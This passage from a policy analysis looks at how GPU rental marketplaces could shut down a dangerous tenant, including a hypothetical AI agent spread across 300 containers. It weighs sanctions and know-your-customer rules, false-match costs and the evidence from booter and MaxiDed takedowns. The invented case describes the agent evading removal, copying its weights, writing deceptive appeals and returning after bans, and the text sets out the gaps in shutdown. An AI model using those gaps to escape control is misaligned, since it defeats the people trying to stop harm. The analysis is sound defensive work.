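The November rule may face a legal challenge. BIS had supported the proposed Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers to regulate rented computing, but it issued the rule without waiting for the bill. It also now claims that its rules have covered some of these rentals since October 2023. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) says this will surprise many companies that had understood the rentals to be lawful. BIS would reply that it is regulating the use of chips already under its control, and that a ban on selling chips to a Chinese company does little if the company can rent them in a neighboring country. A court might accept that argument for chips exported after the rule took effect but reject the claim about earlier rentals.

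The Remote Access Security Act would settle much of the dispute about future rentals. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. By early December the Senate hadn't passed it, and several lawmakers wanted to attach it and similar bills to the annual defence bill. In *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, the think tank IAPS supports the bill but argues that the Senate version defines cloud services too narrowly. The wording matters to GPU marketplaces because an operator that connects tenants to other people's machines may not fit a definition written for companies with their own data centres.

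| Measure | Position in early December 2026 | Possible effect on a GPU marketplace |
|---|---|---|
| BIS guidance of May 2025 | Issued as guidance on existing rules | Chip suppliers look more closely at hosts that train models for Chinese companies |
| BIS rule of November 2026 | In force, with public comments open until 19 January 2027 | Very large rentals abroad may need a licence |
| Remote Access Security Act | Passed by the House, not by the Senate | BIS would have clearer power over rentals |
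| Identity rule for cloud companies | Proposed in 2024, with no final rule found | American operators would have to verify foreign tenants |

### The proposed identity rule

The identity rule could affect more marketplace tenants than the chip rule, because its main requirement has no comparable size threshold. The Commerce Department proposed it in January 2024. Under the text reproduced by Justia (2024), American companies that rent out computing infrastructure would have to verify the identity of foreign customers who open or keep an account.

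The Department of Commerce's proposed know-your-customer rule for cloud providers seems to have stalled. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, a summary in the research database AGORA based on a copy from March 2025, still described the rule as unfinished. The department's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* doesn't list it among the main Bureau of Industry and Security actions for the 2026 fiscal year. The statement covers only the most important plans, so the department may still revive the rule. For now, Vast.ai can't cite it as a reason to demand a tenant's passport, but it can still demand one under its own policy.

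If the rule took effect, operators would collect details that help them recognise a returning tenant. *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy*, from the civil-liberties group Center for Democracy & Technology, lists these details, including the customer's name, telephone number, card number or wallet address, and the IP address and time of each visit. An operator that had banned a tenant could check a new account against all of these details.

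A dangerous customer may pass the identity check with valid documents. In its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), ITIF doubts that the rule would have stopped Volt Typhoon, a group of Chinese state hackers, because the group used valid accounts. An AI agent could likewise use a cooperative or careless human's account. The check would still give investigators a person to question, which a new email address does not.

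i2Coalition's *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) proposed letting companies rely on customers' own statements about the AI models they were training. This would spare companies from inspecting private work, but a hostile agent could lie.

### Harm to lawful tenants

Because an operator can be liable for a sanctions violation even when it isn't at fault, it has a reason to refuse anyone who looks even slightly like a sanctioned person. If a marketplace has 50,000 tenants and its software wrongly flags one in 200, that is 250 innocent people. Some will share a name with someone on a sanctions list, and others will be travelling or using a connection that appears to come from a sanctioned place. The operator gains almost nothing by keeping a customer who spends $20 a month, so it may close the account without checking carefully.

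Sanctions on a place affect everyone who lives there, including people who have done nothing wrong. An Iranian student who wants to train a small medical model may be unable to rent a GPU from an American company, while a criminal in the same city avoids the block by using a foreign internet connection. OFAC licenses some communications services for ordinary Iranians, but a small marketplace may block the whole country to avoid studying the exceptions.

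After OFAC sanctioned Tornado Cash, someone used the service to send small, unsolicited amounts of cryptocurrency to celebrities' public wallets. Software that treated every contact with Tornado Cash as suspicious would have flagged those wallets. Anyone could do the same to an honest Akash tenant by sending her a few cents from a sanctioned address and then reporting her to her host.

CDT points out that identity checks meant to separate foreign customers from Americans would require cloud companies to demand proof of status from Americans as well. The companies would then hold years of records that thieves could steal. CDT also argues that the proposed reporting duties conflict with the Stored Communications Act's limits on giving customer details to the government.

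The strongest argument for accepting some of these drawbacks is that a sanctions match forces an operator to act even when it would rather keep a paying customer. That argument applies when the match is real, so it doesn't justify calling a tenant sanctioned because she seems dangerous, or blocking a country because one agent's requests came from there. Operators can avoid many mistakes by checking a second detail, such as a date of birth or a wallet's history, before they treat a shared name as a match. If they believe an unlisted tenant is dangerous, they should end the job under their terms of service and tell her why.

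## Removing one tenant from all four marketplaces

A tenant can rent from Vast.ai, io.net, Dispersed and Akash at the same time, and no operator can stop her jobs on another operator's marketplace. The table compares what each operator could do at the five places where someone can refuse a job.

| Marketplace | Account | Listing | Matching | Running container | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
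| Vast.ai | Inferred | Documented | Inferred | Documented | Documented |
| io.net | Inferred | Documented | Inferred | Inferred | Unknown |
| Dispersed | Contractual only | Contractual only | Contractual only | Contractual only | Contractual only |
| Akash, tenant pays by card | Inferred | Absent | Inferred | Inferred | Inferred |
| Akash, tenant holds her own key | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |

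A control is "documented" if public evidence shows the operator's systems using it, even for another purpose. It is "contractual only" if the operator's terms give it the right but there is no public evidence of a working command. It is "inferred" if the operator runs the system involved and could very probably use it this way, but hasn't described doing so. It is "absent" if the operator doesn't seem to hold the necessary credential.

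Vast.ai stops containers when a balance runs out, and io.net removed hosts in 2024, but none of the documented controls comes from a case where an operator removed a dangerous tenant.

The two Akash rows describe what Overclock Labs can do. Hosts can still refuse or stop either kind of tenant on their own machines. Overclock may have more power over Homenode machines than the table suggests.

### The order of action

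An operator that has decided to remove a tenant should take six steps, with as little time between them as possible.

1. Preserve the records, because later steps can destroy them. The operator can copy the account's list of containers, payments and IP addresses without touching the running program. On Akash, the host should also save the manifest. Terminating the workload on his machine removes it, according to Akash Network's *Akash Provider FAQ and Guide*, and the blockchain never had a copy.
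2. Stop the running jobs, because they are doing the harm. Locking the account first could warn the program while it still has a machine to work from.
3. Freeze the account and cancel its API keys. Vast.ai's *vastai stop instance* explains that a tenant can start a stopped instance again if the machine has room, so a program with a working key could undo the stop within seconds.
4. Block new jobs. The freeze covers only one account, so the operator should look for others that share its card, wallet or IP addresses.
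5. Hold the tenant's money, because a refund could pay for her next machine.
6. Notify the hosts and the other marketplaces. Hosts can confirm that the containers are gone, and other operators can search for the same tenant. By this point the operator knows which details identify her.

If the program is hurting someone, the operator shouldn't wait to finish copying records before stopping it. One employee can copy the records while another stops the containers.

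A complainant who knows that the tenant is on several marketplaces should contact all of them at the start. She could ask them to stop the containers at the same agreed time, so that the disappearance of copies on one marketplace doesn't warn copies on another. It would be reasonable to wait a few minutes for a slow operator, but probably not a few hours.

An Akash host who closes a lease must pick one of the four reason codes listed in Akash Network's *Lease Management*: an unstable workload or environment, planned decommissioning, a tenant who never sent a manifest, or an unspecified reason. No code covers abuse or court orders, so the codes don't show how often Akash hosts remove tenants for either.

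Akash Network's *Operations* mentions that a host can also block particular container images. But the host learns which image a tenant wants only when her manifest arrives, after she has a lease. The block can therefore end her job quickly, but it can't stop the blockchain from matching her with that host.

If a customer pays by card, a single command described in Akash Network's *Deployment Lifecycle* closes her deployment's leases and returns the unused funds to her Console account. Overclock can hold the funds there.

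Akash Network's guides disagree about whether a self-custodial tenant gets her unspent escrow back when the host closes the lease. *Deployments & Lifecycle* says she does, while the provider guide says she gets it back only when she closes the deployment herself. If the provider guide is right, the money stays in her deployment, where she can use it to pay another host.

*For Neoclouds*, Vast.ai's page for data-centre hosts, says hosts can set a maximum rental term, such as one hour, 24 hours or seven days. A host with a 24-hour limit gets the machine back within a day, even if Vast.ai ignores the host's complaint about a tenant.

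### An invented case of 300 containers

Suppose an AI agent is running 300 containers: 120 on Vast.ai, 80 on io.net, 40 on Dispersed and 60 on Akash. It runs 45 of the Akash containers through Console and holds its own key for the other 15. Suppose also that the operators can stop any container they identify, except those 15, and that no host helps.

If the operators identify all of the other 285 containers, only the 15 remain, or 5% of the original 300. If they identify 80% of the 285, they stop 228 and miss 57. Those 57 and the 15 make 72 containers still running, or 24%.

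| Share of the 285 identified | Missed | Self-custodial | Still running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 15 | 15 (5%) |
| 95% | 14 | 15 | 29 (10%) |
| 80% | 57 | 15 | 72 (24%) |
| 60% | 114 | 15 | 129 (43%) |

At an 80% detection rate, almost four times as many containers keep running because the operators fail to find them as because the operators can't shut them down. At 95%, the two causes are about equal. Below that rate, an investigator would usually gain more by helping Vast.ai and io.net find the remaining accounts than by arguing about whether Akash is decentralized.

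The 15 self-custodial containers may be the easiest to find. Once an investigator knows the wallet, she can look up on the blockchain which hosts are running them. If three hosts are running all 15, three phone calls might be enough to get them shut down. The 57 missed containers are listed in private company databases under names that nobody has connected to the agent.

Operators find containers by finding accounts, so an 80% detection rate could leave the agent with 57 small accounts or with one account running 57 containers. One more match on a payment card would let operators remove all the remaining containers in the second case, but very few in the first.

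The number of surviving copies also determines how much time the operators gain from a removal. If the copies doubled every day, 72 would grow to 288, nearly the original number, in two days, while 15 would take four days to reach 240. Real growth would depend on money and available GPUs, but with these numbers, perfect detection gives the operators only about two more days, which they would have to use to get the hosts' help.

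Each operator has different clues to a tenant's identity. Vast.ai may have an IP address, Dispersed a legal name and Overclock a payment card. Sharing these clues could help an operator find accounts it has missed, but it could also spread a false accusation. An operator that warns the others should send its evidence, such as the wallet and the times of the attack, and each recipient should check it before removing anyone.

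### The cost of a wrong match

Suppose a marketplace has 100,000 accounts, 20 of which belong to offenders. It runs a test that catches 90% of the offenders and wrongly flags 1% of the other accounts. The test finds 18 offenders and flags about 1,000 innocent accounts, so about one flagged account in 57 belongs to an offender.

Offenders are so rare that, for half the flagged accounts to belong to them, the test could wrongly flag only about one innocent account in 5,500. Adding a second test that was equally good and made unrelated mistakes would leave about 16 offenders and ten innocent accounts. But two tests often make the same mistakes. A researcher who runs legitimate AI agents might rent many machines at odd hours through a program and look suspicious on both.

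A complaint from a victim makes the test much more useful. If she supplies an IP address and a time, the operator might have to check only the eight tenants on one machine instead of 100,000. If seven of them are innocent, there is only about a 7% chance that the test wrongly flags any of those seven. Operators should therefore be much more willing to act on the result after a specific complaint than after a search of every account.

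Whether to stop all 1,018 flagged accounts while someone reviews them depends on the harm on each side. Let *h* be the harm from leaving one offender running during the review, and *c* the cost of stopping one innocent tenant. Stopping them all does more good than harm if:

18*h* > 1,000*c*

To justify a stop, an offender must do more than about 56 times as much harm as a mistaken stop would. An agent attacking a hospital would easily meet that threshold if the stop lasted an hour and the tenant could then resume, but a spammer might not. The harm of a mistaken stop, *c*, would be far higher if the operator deleted a student's data after a month of training.

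The best argument for stopping containers before destroying them is that a reviewer can then correct a mistake. On Vast.ai the reviewer may not be able to undo it fully, because another tenant may have taken the GPU by then and the company keeps charging for storage while the container is stopped. An operator that stops an innocent tenant's container should at least refund the storage charge.

Reviewing 1,018 accounts at 15 minutes each would also take one person more than six weeks. The reviewer should start with accounts that match a complaint or are using the most GPUs. The operator should set a deadline and automatically release any account that nobody has found a reason to keep stopped by then.

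To appeal, a tenant needs to know which job the operator stopped, which rule it relied on and where to reply. Someone who didn't make the first decision should decide the appeal. A dangerous tenant could learn from the explanation, but an operator can reduce this risk by describing the conduct it objects to, such as an attack on a named server, without explaining how it detected the account.

An AI agent could also write a convincing appeal, so the operator could ask for a person who will prove their identity and accept responsibility for the workload. Most innocent companies could find such a person quickly, while an agent with no human behind it would have to deceive or recruit someone. Tenants without accepted identity documents would struggle to meet this request, so the operator should let them offer other evidence, such as confirmation from a university.

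Akash Network's *Lease Termination Reasons* (2024) proposed showing tenants why a lease ended, because they often blamed the host when the real cause was an empty balance or a faulty container. Akash completed the change in June 2026. But if a host closes a lease over suspected abuse, the tenant may see only that the reason was unspecified, and Akash has no marketplace-wide process for appealing the host's decision.

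### Do removed customers come back?

There don't seem to be any studies of tenants removed from GPU marketplaces. The closest evidence comes from police action against booters, which are services that sell distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks for as little as a few dollars a month. These attacks flood a website or internet connection with traffic until it stops working.

In December 2022 the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to 48 of the largest booters, which took about half the working booters offline. Police seized 13 more domains in May 2023. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) studied both waves. Some of the researchers had worked with the police on the operation.

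The researchers logged visits to the seized domains, watched the booters' Telegram channels for new addresses and every Monday recorded the attack counts that 207 booters reported. They also had attack records from the security company NETSCOUT and from two networks of decoy servers. They compared the weekly number of attacks with the number predicted from earlier trends and the time of year.

| | December 2022 | May 2023 |
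|---|---|---|
| Booters that lost domains | 48 | 11, including nine from December |
| Booters that returned | 25 (52%) | 11 (100%) |
| Median time from seizure to return | 19 hours | 42 hours |
| Median time from registering a new domain to return | 8 hours | 2 hours |
| Effect on attacks worldwide | 20–40% fewer, for about six weeks at most | No clear effect |

Even the six-week effect may be partly seasonal, because attacks often fall around Christmas. The returning booters' new domains got 80–90% fewer visits than their old ones, but attacks recovered anyway, which Vu and colleagues attribute to smaller booters that started up. Seizures in December 2018 had also reduced attacks for only a few weeks. Authorities seized 53 more domains in April 2026, according to The Hacker News (2026), so the market had survived.

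The booters' operators are the best comparison for a GPU marketplace's tenants, because they were customers of the companies that sell domains. When they lost their domains, they bought new ones. The share of seized domains with American registrations fell from 88% in December to 69% in May. The May figure covers only 13 domains, but the drop suggests that some operators were moving away from companies that American police could easily reach.

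An AI agent might return more often than the booters did. Two of the 23 booters that never came back after December openly gave up, and their operators advertised their domains and source code or looked for freelance work. Fear of arrest may discourage an agent's human backer, but a program acting alone doesn't have that reason to quit. The returning booters also needed customers to find their new addresses. An agent needs this only if it earns its money by selling something.

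Other differences would slow an agent down. A booter could return with a new domain, but an agent needs a GPU, enough money to rent it, and time to copy its weights. The booters' return times therefore can't be used to predict how quickly AI agents would return, but they suggest that operators should expect some removed tenants to try again within days, and that a second round of removals may achieve less than the first.

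Some automated customers may keep sending requests to a supplier that no longer serves them. Months after the December seizures, a seized booter was still receiving hundreds of requests a day from a single API key, each for a three-hour attack. A simple agent might likewise keep sending requests to a marketplace that has banned it, which would help the operator recognise the agent, though a more capable one would probably try another supplier.

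The effects of measures aimed at people sometimes lasted longer than those of seizures. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought search adverts warning that DDoS attacks are illegal. Attacks on British targets stayed flat during the campaign while attacks on other countries rose, but the apparent effect vanished soon after the adverts stopped. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* (2025), a blog post about the same research, argues that the aim should be "ensuring the market never feels stable again". An unstable market could put off teenagers and casual buyers, but it would affect an agent much less, except by raising its costs.

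### A marketplace for criminals' servers

*Platforms in Everything* (Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues, 2019) studied MaxiDed, a business structured more like a GPU marketplace. On MaxiDed, 14 merchants resold servers from 394 hosting companies, mostly to customers who wanted to break those companies' rules. Dutch and Thai police closed it in May 2018. The study used MaxiDed's seized database, which covered more than seven years, 6,782 paying customers and 14,256 servers.

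The hosting companies could refuse customers only one server at a time, much as Akash hosts can with a self-custodial tenant. They shut down 2,656 of the servers (19%) early, and no more than 23% in any category of abuse. Most of the other servers ran to the end of their leases or beyond.

Customers paid in advance and got no refund after an early shutdown. In the riskiest category, they typically rented for 31 days, and those who lost a server early lost a median of six days. About 19% of these rentals ended early, so the lost time was worth roughly 4% of the total rent, treating the median loss as the average. A loss this small was unlikely to drive many customers away.

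Noroozian and colleagues didn't track where customers went after the police closed MaxiDed, so their study can't show how long the closure reduced abuse. It does show that scattered refusals by hosts can become an ordinary business cost. One reason was that customers had plenty of alternatives, since only about 20% of the server packages that openly allowed abuse ever sold. An agent that needs a scarce GPU would have fewer alternatives.

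The comparison is also limited because MaxiDed wanted these customers and helped them. It charged fees to reinstall servers after a shutdown, and asked one customer for $300 to restore a server suspended over abuse complaints. A GPU marketplace that cooperates with investigators could cancel a tenant's whole account instead of finding her another machine. MaxiDed made only about $280,000 in profit over seven years, before staff and office costs, and the researchers thought slightly higher operating costs might have made it unsustainable. An agent that barely covers its rent could be similarly vulnerable to higher costs, but one with a rich backer wouldn't be.

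### Signs of an incomplete removal

An operator shouldn't close the case just because the account page says "suspended". Any of these signs means that someone should keep looking:

- The operator's list of stopped containers doesn't match the hosts' lists. If Vast.ai says it stopped 120 and hosts can confirm only 117, three are unaccounted for.
- An Akash lease has closed on the blockchain, but its workload is still on the host's machine. Akash Network advises hosts to compare the two lists and check that the workload has disappeared.
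- A Vast.ai instance has stopped but still exists, and an API key that can restart it still works.
- An Akash deployment is still open, or someone is still adding money to its escrow.
- A serverless endpoint or an outside script keeps requesting new machines.
- A new account appears with the same card, funding wallet or unusual container image. This is a reason to investigate, not proof.
- Somebody opens a backup of the program's data after the last known container has stopped.
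- The victim still sees the same attack, perhaps from a different address.

Operators should probably check for the tenant's return every few hours for the first three days, then daily for several weeks. They should also ask the victim to report any new activity. One check the next morning isn't enough, because half of the booters that returned after the December seizures took longer than 19 hours, and the mean was 66 hours, so some took much longer.
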